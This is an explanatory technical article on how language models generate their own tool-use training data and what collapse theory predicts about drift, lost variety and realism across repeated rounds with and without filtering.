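# Training tool-using language models on their own synthetic data: contamination, drift and loss of realism over repeated rounds

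## How models write their own tool-use training data

A large language model only produces text, so it cannot look up a fare, move a meeting or charge a card by itself. Developers therefore train it to write tool calls, which are structured outputs, usually in JSON format, that name a function and give its arguments. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. Assistants that search the web, edit files or book travel work roughly this way.

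Models learn to write tool calls from examples, and other models write most of those examples. Developers call this synthetic data. Models can generate every part of an example, including the tools, the user's request, the calls, and often the replies that real software would have sent. Developers also repeat the process, so that a model trained on generated examples helps generate the examples for the next one. It is unclear whether such data stays close to what real users ask and what real software returns. With ordinary text, repeated training on model output can cause models to lose rare cases first, and later most of their variety and accuracy. Researchers call this model collapse, though they define it in different ways.

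### Tools, schemas and a common standard

A model needs a description of a tool before it can call that tool. The formal part of the description is the schema, which gives the tool's name, its parameters and the types of value each parameter allows. Because a schema is exact, a short program can check any call against it.

Many developers now publish their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. A program that offers tools in this format is called an MCP server. Under the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition contains a unique name, a plain-language description, an input schema and, optionally, an output schema for the replies. A call to an unknown tool, or a malformed request, produces a protocol error. A well-formed call that the tool cannot carry out produces an ordinary reply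 with an error flag and a message that the model can use to try again. In one example from the specification, the tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past.

### Why developers generate the examples

Few records of real people using real tools are available as an alternative to synthetic data. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a lack of good logs of real calls. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) names cost, complexity, privacy and access as the obstacles to using real environments at scale. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) adds that letting a model access the live system at all is risky in companies with strict data security. Hand-written tasks are also too few. By *Firefly*'s count, recent tests of tool-using models offer tens to hundreds of tasks each, while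 even an economical training recipe for a search assistant used 2,400.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, gave an unusually clear account of the scale in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on the model of that name. These are the tasks on which it trained the model to use tools:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Tools and environment | Source of the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | real | generated |
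| Software repair | 24,667 | real | extracted from the internet |
| Problems solved by running code | 5,908 | real | extracted from the internet |
| General tasks, such as trip planning | 4,417 | generated | generated |

Models generated the requests for nearly two thirds of these 85,267 tasks. DeepSeek says none of the requests came from interactions with real users. The software-repair tasks are based on problems that people reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, but for the general tasks, a model created both the requests and the 1,827 environments.

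### A flight booking, step by step

An invented record shows how the usual pipeline works. It begins with a tool definition:

```json
{
  "name": "search_flights",
  "description": "List flights between two airports on one day",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "origin": { "type": "string" },
      "destination": { "type": "string" },
      "date": { "type": "string" }
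    },
    "required": ["origin", "destination", "date"]
  }
}
```

A second tool, `book_flight`, takes a flight's identifier and a passenger's name. Developers can copy tool definitions from real servers or have a model write them. The Kimi K2 team did both, fetching more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub and generating over 20,000 synthetic ones. To generate the synthetic tools, the team started with broad areas such as financial trading or robot control and split them into narrower applications.

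To create tasks, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in *K2-Horizon* (2026), starts with only the name of a domain, such as flight booking. A model designs a database, fills it, and writes the tools that read and change it. The pipeline then draws a graph of the tools, with an arrow wherever one tool's output supplies another's input. For example, an arrow runs from `search_flights` to `book_flight` because the first returns a flight identifier that the second takes as input. Every task is a path through this graph, which rules out calls to tools that do not exist. For each path, a model writes a request and a verifier, a program that inspects the database afterwards. The request here might be "I need to get from Oslo to Lisbon on 12 March, on the cheapest flight that leaves before noon." The verifier would then check for one new booking, on the right flight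 and under the right name. The K2 Team keeps a task only if a reference solution runs, the verifier accepts the resulting database, and the verifier rejects the original database.

A model also generates the customer's side of the conversation. Our customer has not given a passenger name, and the assistant will have to ask for it. The K2 Team creates such gaps on purpose by leaving one to three key details out of the request. Meanwhile the model in the assistant's role writes its first call:

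```json
{
  "name": "search_flights",
  "arguments": { "origin": "OSL", "destination": "LIS", "date": "2027-03-12" }
}
```

Each tool call needs a reply, and *BehaviorPilot* (2026) sorts existing methods by where that reply comes from: a real tool, a language model that simulates the tool, or a synthetic environment that runs as actual code. A real airline system would return authentic fares, but live services change, go offline and limit repeated requests, and the booking would buy a real ticket. A simulating model can stand in for any tool, including tools that never existed. The Kimi K2 team's simulator keeps track of what earlier calls changed and mixes in partial failures and odd cases. However, a simulated reply may not match what the actual tool would have returned. In a coded environment, the booking changes a row in a database, although a model invented that row.

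Suppose the reply lists three flights, one of them at 07:40 for 118 euros. The assistant asks for the passenger's name, calls `book_flight` and confirms the booking. The full record of the request, calls, replies and final answer is called a trajectory.

A filter then decides whether to keep each generated example. *LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) applied two checks in turn. Fixed rules tested each call's syntax, required parameters and types, and then a language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the call suited the conversation and the user's intent. Both checks are external filters because neither depended on the model being trained. A self-filter uses that model's own scores or judgements, so it changes whenever the model does. Some filters are hard to classify as one or the other. DeepSeek's verifiers for its general tasks are plain code, but the company kept a task only if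 DeepSeek-V3.2 solved it at least once in 100 attempts, so the tasks it kept depended on what the model could already do.

The remaining trajectories become training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the assistant's steps, and *EnvFactory* (2026) splits each trajectory into one example per step. The flight record would yield one example that ends in the search, another that ends in the question about the name, and so on. *EnvFactory* also removes failed calls, which probably gives the model less practice at recovering from errors than it will need with real software. Crouse and colleagues instead had a model add mistaken calls and error messages to clean conversations. In reinforcement learning, developers keep the task and the verifier, let the model make its own attempts, and reward those that pass.

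Models can also write the request last. Lu and colleagues have a strong model call real tools, record what comes back, and then write a request that those results answer. This guarantees that the request has an answer, but it also bases the request on whatever the tools happened to return, whereas a real customer starts from something they want.

### Rounds, and arrangements that resemble them

In a synthetic round, a model generates data, a filter removes part of it, and a model trains on what remains and then generates the next batch. Many pipelines that look circular in a diagram do not complete this cycle. The outcome depends heavily on whether old data stays in the mix and whether any of it is real.

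Often a stronger model generates a single round of training data for a weaker one. Crouse and colleagues generated conversations with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, kept 5,000 after filtering, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The smaller model picks up the larger one's habits and mistakes, but these don't compound, because the smaller model never generates data for a successor.

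The worry about collapse concerns a model that trains on its own output and then generates again. DeepSeek's report describes roughly one round of this. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the search questions and prepared the software-repair environments, and the company used the resulting tasks to train DeepSeek-V3.2. Longer chains form across releases and organisations. The Kimi K2 team used an earlier model, K1.5, to generate candidate answers for K2's fine-tuning data. The EnvFactory team then built its environments mainly with a later version of Kimi K2 and generated trajectories with DeepSeek-V3.2. Each step looks like one model teaching another once, but the whole chain is closer to repeated rounds, and probably no single team could measure the change from its start to its end.

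Zhang and colleagues held the generator fixed and changed only the student. In every round Qwen3-32B wrote the new examples and judged them, while a student of 8 billion parameters trained on the result. With the labels simplified, their training set for round *j* + 1 is

$$D_{j+1} = E_j \cup N_j \cup H_j \cup S_j$$

where *E* holds the cases in which the student's call or the reference call turned out to be wrong, *N* the new examples that Qwen3-32B wrote as variations on those cases, *H* the cases on which the student was unsure, and *S* a small batch of unused examples from the original seed data. Retraining cannot change the generator's habits here, because nobody retrains the generator. The mix of subjects can still move, since the student's errors steer it. There is also a leak. Whenever the judge rated the student's call above the reference call, the student's call became the new reference,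 and to that extent the student did train on its own output.

A model can also rewrite data many times with no training in between. DeepSeek's agent for general tasks proposed a simple task, then made it harder in steps, revising the solution and the verifier each time and adding tools when the existing set fell short. Output can lose variety even without retraining, so a loss of variety alone doesn't show that retraining caused a collapse. When the K2 Team ran several agents in parallel to turn published science problems into tasks, the agents converged on a few problem types. In materials science, most tasks moved toward elastic tensors and Debye temperatures, two standard properties of crystals, until the team gave each agent its own subfield.

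### Tools, requests, calls and replies can drift separately

Drift is any change, from round to round, in the distribution of generated data relative to a fixed reference. Narrowing is drift toward less variety, with fewer tools, kinds of request, argument values or call sequences. A single measure for a whole dataset can miss both, because the parts of a trajectory often have different origins. *ToolSpace* (2026) notes that Toucan-1.5M, a public dataset of 1.5 million trajectories on 495 MCP servers, combines synthetic instructions with real executions. Its requests can therefore drift with the model that generates them, even though its tool replies are what the software returned.

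Synthetic tools may differ from real ones even before the first training round. *GTM* (2025), which trains a model to simulate tools, compared the names and descriptions of the simulated tools in its training data with those of more than 39,000 real tool entries from one MCP marketplace. The overlap was just over 20%, which the researchers considered substantial, though it means that most of the tools did not overlap.

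The K2 Team found that a model left to write web-browsing tasks favoured short look-up questions. It wrote too few purchase requests, requests with several conditions, and vague requests, all of which real users produce. To correct this, the team chose the intent, difficulty and ambiguity of each task outside the model. This is a bias within one batch, not drift between rounds, but it suggests that repeated rounds would lean toward simple requests if nobody intervened.

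Call sequences can also become shorter. In an early trial, Lu and colleagues let a model pick among tools at random. One call's output was never usable as the next call's input, and essentially every task ended up as a single look-up. In the flight example, the equivalent failure would be a dataset with many searches but no bookings. They fixed the problem with a graph of compatible tools, much like the K2 Team's.

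Simulated tool replies tend to become less detailed. The K2 Team reports that language models asked to simulate the data behind a tool produced simplistic, one-line states, and that web search gave them richer material to build on. Real replies are also hard to use as a fixed reference, because weather, prices and search results change and servers disappear. Lu and colleagues saved the replies they had collected and replayed them during training, which keeps the reference fixed but lets it become outdated.

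### Valid, correct, varied, realistic

The flight record also helps to separate several qualities that discussions of synthetic data tend to run together.

A call is valid if it fits the schema. The search for 12 March is valid, but it would not be if it left out the date.

A tool call is correct if it does what the user asked. If the two airports in a flight search are swapped, the call still passes every schema check and returns flights, but for the wrong journey. Running the call catches some errors that a schema misses, such as a departure date in the past, an example given in the Model Context Protocol specification. It would not catch the swapped airports, which requires a check that compares the call with the trip the user wanted.

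Variety is a property of the whole dataset. A model trained on ten thousand valid and correct bookings, all one-way tickets for one adult, would be poorly prepared to change a return flight for a family of five.

Realism is how closely the generated requests, tools and replies match those of actual use. A generated request might read, "Search flights with origin OSL, destination LIS and date 2027-03-12, then book flight F-20417-B for passenger record 88213." The calls that fulfil it would be valid and correct, but no traveller would write it. Crouse and colleagues give an example of the same fault in which the user tells the assistant to check all the showtimes for a film and then book the first. In their natural version, the user asks for two tickets to the film, and the assistant has to work out that it must look up the times. The EnvFactory team withholds internal identifiers from its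 simulated users, reasoning that real people would not recite them.

Realism can also conflict with the other aims. In one of its pipelines, the K2 Team requires each request to contain every concrete value the assistant needs, including identifiers, except in variants that leave details out on purpose. This makes the task checkable but also makes the request more complete than most people's messages. DeepSeek's published example of a general task is a request for a three-day trip from Hangzhou. The spending limits for meals and sights, and the minimum restaurant ratings, depend on which of three price bands the second night's hotel falls into. The task is hard to solve and easy to verify, as DeepSeek wanted, but a real traveller seems unlikely to send such a request.

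Programs can test whether generated data is valid and, with a good verifier, whether it is correct. Counting measures variety fairly well. To assess realism, Lu and colleagues had a language model score each task from 0 to 10 and dropped anything below 5. This only checks one model's output against what another model rates as plausible. A firmer test would compare generated requests with a sample of real ones, but developers generate the data in large part because real requests are scarce.

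## What the mathematics predicts without filtering

When real requests are scarce, each synthetic round has to build mostly on the previous model's output. Statisticians have worked out the consequences for models simple enough to solve exactly, and most of their results follow because a finite sample misses part of the distribution it is drawn from. They generally assume that developers keep every generated example, but in practice developers discard some.

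### How a tool disappears

Suppose a model uses tools in certain proportions and generates $n$ examples. A new model copies the proportions in those examples exactly and generates the next $n$. If a tool has share $p$, each example misses it with probability $1-p$, and the whole round misses it with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If a tool's share of the examples is 0.001, a round of 1,000 examples has about a 37% chance of containing none that use it, even though such a round contains one on average. With 10,000 examples, the chance falls below 0.005%. If a round contains no examples of the tool, its share in the next model is zero and stays zero in every later round.

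A tool that survives one round can still disappear later, because the share it happens to receive in one round carries over to the next. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that an item with $\lambda$ examples in the original data survives $k$ rounds with probability at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$. A tool with 10 original examples therefore has at least a 63% chance of lasting 10 rounds, and the same bound applies to a tool with 100 examples over 100 rounds. By a closely related formula from the same paper, the tool with share 0.001 has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds.

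A common measure of variety is 1 minus the sum of squared shares, which is the probability that two examples drawn at random use different tools. Sampling leaves each share correct on average but adds a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, so the expected square of a share rises from $p^2$ to $p^2 + p(1-p)/n$. Adding this up over all tools gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)V_t, \qquad V = 1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

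Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, proved this for a simple language model. They also showed that every run eventually ends with a single item, which they call total collapse, and that an item's chance of being the one left equals its original share. Total collapse takes at least on the order of $n$ rounds on average, far more than developers are likely to run when $n$ is in the thousands.

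The early losses matter more. With 1,000 examples per round, expected variety falls by only about 1% over ten rounds, but by then our rare tool has probably disappeared from the data. A developer who tracked only expected variety would see almost nothing wrong.

The relevant $n$ can also be much smaller than the size of the dataset. In the simplified version that Seddik and colleagues analyze, a model learns what to do in each context only from examples of that context. DeepSeek's general tasks, for instance, averaged fewer than three per environment. If some kind of request had 20 examples per round, the expected variety of tools used for it would fall by 5% a round and by 40% over ten rounds.

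Geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model, which describes how gene variants drift in a small population when nothing selects for or against them. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) draws the parallel with language models, and Gilestro (2026) develops it much further in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*.

Argument values can narrow in a similar way. Suppose a model learns only the average and spread of the budgets in its travel requests, then generates new budgets from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with that average and spread. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is slightly too low on average, so the expected variance shrinks by the same factor of $1-1/n$ per round.

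Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when estimating the variance removes that bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. The expected variance then stays constant, yet the variance goes to zero in nearly every run. Gains and losses multiply, so a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original variance. A few runs with very large variance keep the average constant while the rest narrow. Suresh and colleagues find that the spread vanishes over roughly $n$ rounds, which they consider slow. The average budget also shifts randomly, so the curve may end up narrow and in the wrong place.

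### Errors that larger samples do not remove

Sampling error shrinks as each round uses more data, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe two other sources of error that remain even with unlimited data. The first is the form of the model. For example, a single bell curve cannot fit data with two separate peaks. The second is training, because the optimisation method and the objective have biases of their own. If the model's form were the only source of error, the error would occur only once, because after the first misfit each model could copy its predecessor perfectly. In practice the three sources of error combine, and they can compound or partly cancel.

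*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) argues that the best image generators are now good enough to make errors of form less of a worry. I am less confident that this is true of tool calls, where one wrong character in an identifier can make the call fail.

Unlike the copying model, a neural language model can still produce a tool that was missing from a round, because it gives every possible next word or word fragment some probability above zero. The chance may be too small to matter in practice. If the tool's probability has dropped to one in a million per example, a round of 1,000 examples has about a 0.1% chance of containing it. Because no output has zero probability, the model can also produce things that were never in the data, such as a parameter that no tool accepts.

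Gilestro measured how far trained networks depart from the formula's predictions. Two networks that generate sequences assigned some probability to items they had never seen. They lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts, but they also preserved spurious items. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs. Trained only on its own images, it went from thirty distinct types to one within fifteen rounds, while including about 10% real data preserved all thirty. It is unclear which pattern a tool-calling model would follow. Its general training on text probably spreads probability across more outputs, but developers who sample only its most likely outputs reduce that spread.

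A network that spreads probability widely can keep every rare item but in badly wrong proportions, so counting the surviving items overstates how well it matches the real data. For such networks Gilestro used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises a model for rarely producing what is common in the real data.

### Replacement and accumulation

In the results so far, each round's data replaces the previous round's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing data with accumulating it in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. The first model learns from real data and generates new, noisy answers to the same inputs. The next model learns from those answers, and so on. The paper defines model collapse as error on real data growing without limit.

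Let $v$ be the error after one round. With $d$ inputs, $T$ examples per round and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$. After $k$ rounds the errors are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = k\,v, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = v\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v$$

Under replacement, each round adds its own noise in full to the noise from earlier rounds. Under accumulation, round $i$ supplies only a fraction $1/i$ of the training data, so its noise contributes to the squared error with a weight of only $1/i^2$. These weights have a finite sum, so the total error stays bounded however many rounds are run. *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis (Ott, 2025), used random-walk theory to extend such results from averages over many runs to almost every individual run.

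Accumulation also gives later models more data, but this does not explain all of the benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a dataset that grows at the same pace but consists entirely of new output from the latest model. Its error grows slowly but without limit, as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, found that purely synthetic rounds must grow faster than linearly to keep the error bounded, and faster still if the estimation method is biased. In their simplest example, doubling the data every round keeps the final error to twice that of the original real-data estimate, but by the tenth doubling a round is 1,024 times its original size.

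The regression results assume that the inputs have the same distribution in every round and that models regenerate only the answers. For tool use, this means that the distribution of user requests stays fixed while models rewrite the calls, so the theorems don't cover drift in the requests. The bound also measures distance from whatever produced the first dataset. If a model wrote that dataset too, accumulation keeps later rounds close to that model's output, which may not resemble what real users ask.

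### What a small amount of real data does

A real-data anchor can limit the error without an ever-growing dataset. Suppose the model estimates a single quantity, such as the average number of passengers in a booking, and that each round contains 10% new real examples and 90% examples from the current model. The new estimate inherits 90% of the old error. Variance depends on the square, so

$$e_{t+1} = 0.9^2\,e_t + v$$

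where $e$ is the expected squared error and $v$ is the sampling variance of one full round. The error stops rising when the two sides are equal, at $v/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.3 times $v$. With 50% real data the multiple is 1.3, and with 1% it is about 50.

The table compares the four arrangements, with errors in multiples of $v$:

| Arrangement | After 1 round | After 10 | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
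| Replacement | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Replacement with linearly growing, all-synthetic data | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| Replacement with 10% new real data | 1 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Accumulation, starting from real data | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

This result depends on the real examples being new each round. If the same real examples are reused every round, their sampling error never averages out, and a similar calculation gives a limit of about 14.7 times $v$, which is worse than the 10 times $v$ from training on those examples alone. With new real examples each round, the model retains some information from earlier batches and does better than it would if trained on the latest real batch alone.

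The number of real examples matters more than their share, so the 10% figure can mislead. When the real share is small, the error levels off at about $\sigma^2/2m$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single example and $m$ is the number of real examples per round. This limit doesn't depend on the amount of synthetic data. Gilestro found the same for variety. When each round has $m$ real examples and many more synthetic ones, variety settles at about $2m/(2m+1)$ of its level in the real data. One real example per round preserves two thirds of it and ten preserve 95%, however large the round.

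Rare tools need far more real examples than that. A tool with share $p$ appears in a batch of $m$ real examples with probability of about $1-e^{-mp}$. If 100 of the 1,000 examples in each round are real, overall variety would settle at more than 99% of its original level, but a tool with share 0.001 would appear among the real examples in only about one round in ten. To raise that chance to 63%, a developer would need about 1,000 new real examples per round. The number needed therefore depends on the rarest tool the developer wants to keep.

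Real data also protects only what it covers. Gilestro divided 1,000 simulated items into ten topics and added a fixed number of real examples. When all of them came from one topic, they preserved about half of that topic's rare items, compared with 7% when they were spread over all ten. Real flight bookings would presumably do little to preserve rare examples of calendar tool use.

### Strong model collapse and the case for convergence

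Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic result about mixing real and synthetic data. They too used linear regression, but asked what happens when the dataset grows while the synthetic share stays fixed. The synthetic answers come from a source that is wrong by a certain amount, $c^2$. When there are many examples per input, the error is approximately

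$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + s^2c^2$$

where $s$ is the synthetic share. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error reaches a floor. Strong model collapse means this loss of the benefit from additional data. It doesn't require repeated rounds, and the model need not lose its variety or become useless.

According to the paper's abstract, as little as 1% synthetic data can have this effect. The formula supports that, but the error floor at 1% is only one ten-thousandth of $c^2$, which would matter only to a developer with enough data to make every other error smaller still. At 90%, a more likely share in tool-use training, the floor is 81% of $c^2$. Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't make them useful in this setting, because with enough real data the best weight approaches zero.

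More recent work reaches the opposite conclusion under different assumptions. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied a process in which every round adds new real data and new output from the latest model to everything collected before. Nobody has to know which examples are which. They proved that the model's distribution converges to the real one, with a distance after $t$ rounds of at most about

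$$t^{-\min(r,\,\alpha)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the real share of each round's new data and $r$ describes how fast the same learner would improve on real data alone.

Convergence can be very slow. With 10% real data, the upper bound on the distance falls by only about a fifth between the first round and the tenth, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many rounds. The actual distance may fall faster.

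The two results are compatible, and differ mainly in whether the synthetic source improves. In the basic version of strong model collapse, the source is fixed and stays wrong however much data it supplies. In the process that Wang and colleagues studied, each new model has learned from more real data than the last, so its output improves too. Dohmatob and colleagues also analysed a loop in which each model generates the synthetic part of the next mixture. In that loop the error floor disappears, and the error settles at $1/(1-s^2)$ times its usual level, which for 90% synthetic data is the same factor of 5.3 as before. They doubt that this is practical, because it requires a large amount of real data and a reliable way to tell it from synthetic data. If the real share shrinks toward zero, the error again grows with every round.

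The convergence proof also requires that the learner can approach the right distribution when given enough clean data, including data from a mixture of sources, and that the real data is representative. Wang and colleagues show that if the real samples always have the same bias, the process converges to the biased distribution instead.

Tool-use pipelines often meet the conditions for the pessimistic predictions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-32B wrote the new examples in every round and never changed. If its requests were unrealistic, generating more examples with it wouldn't have corrected the error. Pipelines that run real tools get new real data from the tools' replies, but those replies are to generated requests. If the requests are mostly simple searches, the replies are authentic but unrepresentative, much like the biased samples in the proof.

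### Models that train on one another

The theory above mostly covers one model and its successors, but developers also train models on one another's output. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent this as a network with an arrow from each model to those that learn from it. They define collapse as error that grows without limit relative to the error the same learner would have with an equal amount of real data.

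Whether a model collapses depends on where its training data originates. A group of models that train only on one another, with no data from a stable source (real data or a model that nobody retrains), collapses. So does every model that learns from the group, directly or through other models, even if it also has plenty of real data. For example, suppose three companies train only on one another's trajectories, while a fourth combines one company's trajectories with records of its own users. After enough rounds, the fourth company's model collapses too. The fourth company could avoid this by no longer using the other company's trajectories, or all four could avoid it if real data entered the loop and reached all three companies in it.

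By this definition, a student of a frozen teacher, such as the one Zhang and colleagues trained, cannot collapse, though its bounded error may still be large. The chain from K1.5 to Kimi K2 to EnvFactory is not a closed loop either, but would become one if a later Kimi model trained on EnvFactory's data. Collapse would then depend on whether a stable source still fed the loop.

Training on other models' output can also help. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, studied developers who each train on some real data of their own and a shared pool of generated text. In theory and in experiments with language models, a model could learn concepts from the pool that were missing from its own data, but the models also became more alike on the tasks they shared. In tool use, a model that had never seen a calendar tool might learn to call one by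 training on a competitor's published trajectories, and also pick up the competitor's phrasing habits.

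## What filtering changes in theory

The calculations so far leave out filters, so in them a tool's share of the data changes only by chance. In practice, developers almost always filter tool-use data, and filters reject some kinds of example more often than others. In geneticists' terms, this adds selection to random drift. Selection can change a tool's share much faster than drift can, and larger samples do not weaken it.

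### Filtering as reweighting

Suppose a model generates an example $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and a filter accepts it with probability $r(x)$. The accepted examples then have the distribution

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,r(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x)$$

where $Z$ is the overall acceptance rate. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, use this formula to compare different kinds of filter. A filter adds no examples of its own. It only changes the proportions of what the model already produces.

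An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 30% of generated requests are vague, such as "I need to be in Lisbon for a wedding next weekend", and the rest are clear. Examples with vague requests pass a correctness filter 50% of the time, and examples with clear requests pass 90% of the time. Every accepted example is correct. The vague share of the accepted data is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.15}{0.78} \approx 19\%$$

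If the next model reproduces this mix and the pass rates stay the same, the share of vague requests falls to 12% in the second round and 7% in the third. Each round multiplies the ratio of vague to clear requests by 5/9, so after ten rounds about 0.1% of requests are vague.

The overall pass rate rises from 78% in the first round to 85% in the third. A developer might take this as progress, although the model has not improved at either kind of request.

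Without the filter, the share of vague requests would stay at 30% on average, but the data would include many wrong calls. Over three rounds of 1,000 examples each, chance alone would reduce the expected variety of requests, as measured in the previous section, by 0.3%, while the filter reduces it by 70%. A correctness filter can therefore speed up the loss of realism even when it works perfectly.

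The model's output distribution stops changing only when every kind of example it still produces has the same acceptance rate. Until then, probability moves toward the kinds the filter accepts most often. Kinds that tie for the highest acceptance rate keep their original proportions relative to one another. Even a very strict filter would leave the mix of vague and clear requests unchanged if it rejected both equally often.

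### Why pass rates differ

Vague requests could fail more often because the assistant has more to work out and makes more mistakes. The verifier could also reject some correct bookings, for example when several flights would suit the traveller but it accepts only one. The formula treats both cases the same way.

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CasualSynth*, measured a gap of this kind in simulated intensive-care data. They gave Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, facts for each record and used a program to check that the text it wrote matched them. On the first attempt, 82% of typical records passed, but only 18% of atypical ones did. The researchers attribute the gap to the model's tendency to replace unusual facts with more familiar ones. Discarding the failures would cut the ratio of atypical to typical records to 22% of its original level. Allowing up to ten attempts, with feedback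 after each failure, raised the pass rates to 99% and 88%, which would preserve 89% of the original ratio.

*DART-Math* (2024) found a similar bias in a set of mathematics problems whose creators had kept only correct answers. More than half of the hardest questions were missing. Models of the time could probably have solved most of them, since they could solve over 99% of a related test set given enough attempts.

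Repeated attempts help because they bring the pass rates closer together. In the invented example, three independent attempts per request would raise the pass rates to 87.5% and 99.9%, and the share of vague requests after three rounds would be 22% instead of 7%. DeepSeek used a looser rule, keeping a task if the model solved it at least once in 100 attempts. A task the model solves 5% of the time would almost certainly be kept, but one it solves once in a thousand attempts would have only about a 10% chance of being kept.

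The loss compounds only if the filtered data affects the next round's requests. Song and colleagues assume a fixed mix of prompts and apply the filter to the answers. If a developer reused the same requests every round and discarded the failures, 19% of the training examples would have vague requests each time. The share would fall to 7% only if the newly trained model also wrote the next requests. The pass rates could change too, because training might make the model better at vague requests, or the shortage of vague examples might make it worse.

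Filtering does not always reduce variety. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model trained for two rounds on its own programs, filtered by an automatic check, and the number of distinct working programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) used Self-BLEU, a score that rises as outputs become more alike. Over five rounds of training on mathematics, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.64 without a filter, but only to 0.35 when a program checked the reasoning. Both results concern the variety of solutions, so they do not rule out that requests become less varied.

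### When a model filters its own output

Song and colleagues proved that a self-filter can have no effect at all. Suppose that, for a given request, it accepts every output the model is likely to produce with the same probability $\kappa$. The overall acceptance rate is then also $\kappa$, and

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\kappa}{\kappa} = p(x)$$

If a self-filter discards examples at random, training on the accepted examples is the same as training on unfiltered ones, whatever the value of $\kappa$. Even a filter that discards three quarters of the data does nothing useful in this case, so a low acceptance rate is no evidence that the filter works.

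For example, a model that often swaps the two airports in a flight search may also score the swapped searches as correct, so they would pass the filter as often as any others. In the same researchers' experiments with code models, one self-filter's scores rose while the models' correctness fell.

The theorem assumes equal acceptance and does not prove that training leads to it. The same algebra applies to external filters, so a schema check that every call passes has no effect on that round's data. When the output gets worse, the schema check starts rejecting malformed calls again, but the self-filter may have changed along with the model and continue to accept them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses loops in which the preferences behind the filter shift with the model, and identifies preference drift and a collapse of diversity as risks.

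A self-filter that stays close to a good external one is much safer. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap between the two filters' acceptance probabilities for any output, and let $z_0$ be the lowest acceptance rate of the external filter on any request. Song and colleagues' bound is

$$\sum_x \left|q_{\text{self}}(x) - q_{\text{external}}(x)\right| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{z_0}$$

The proof in their appendix gives a slightly looser bound, with $z_0-\varepsilon$ in the denominator, but regrouping its terms gives the tighter one. Half of the left-hand side is the share of the accepted data that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If the filters never differ by more than 0.05 and the external filter accepts at least half of the output, that share is at most 10%. Harder tasks need a more accurate self-filter because the external filter accepts less of the output. If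 it accepts only a tenth, the limit rises to 50%.

High average agreement between the filters is not enough, because $\varepsilon$ is their worst-case disagreement. A model could agree with human reviewers on 97% of examples and still be wrong about most vague requests. The bound also covers only one round, and it measures distance from the external filter's choices, which may themselves favour clear requests.

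### Real data and old data in a filtered loop

People also act as filters when they choose which generated outputs to keep or publish. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a loop in which a user picks one of $K$ generated images and the next model trains on the picks. The chance of picking an image is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is now a reward, a number that represents how much people like the image. When $K$ is large, the distribution after $t$ rounds is

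$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

Ten rounds of filtering with a mild preference have the same effect as one round with a preference ten times as strong. The average of $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the reward for output $x$, provably rises every round while its variance shrinks to zero. In the end, the model produces only the highest-reward outputs, in the same relative proportions as at the start.

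A filter can also change the mix of content without selecting for it directly. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Ferbach and colleagues favoured images that a classifier could label confidently, whatever the label. The class shares became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A judge that scores tool calls by how clearly they fit the request would probably favour common tools in the same way.

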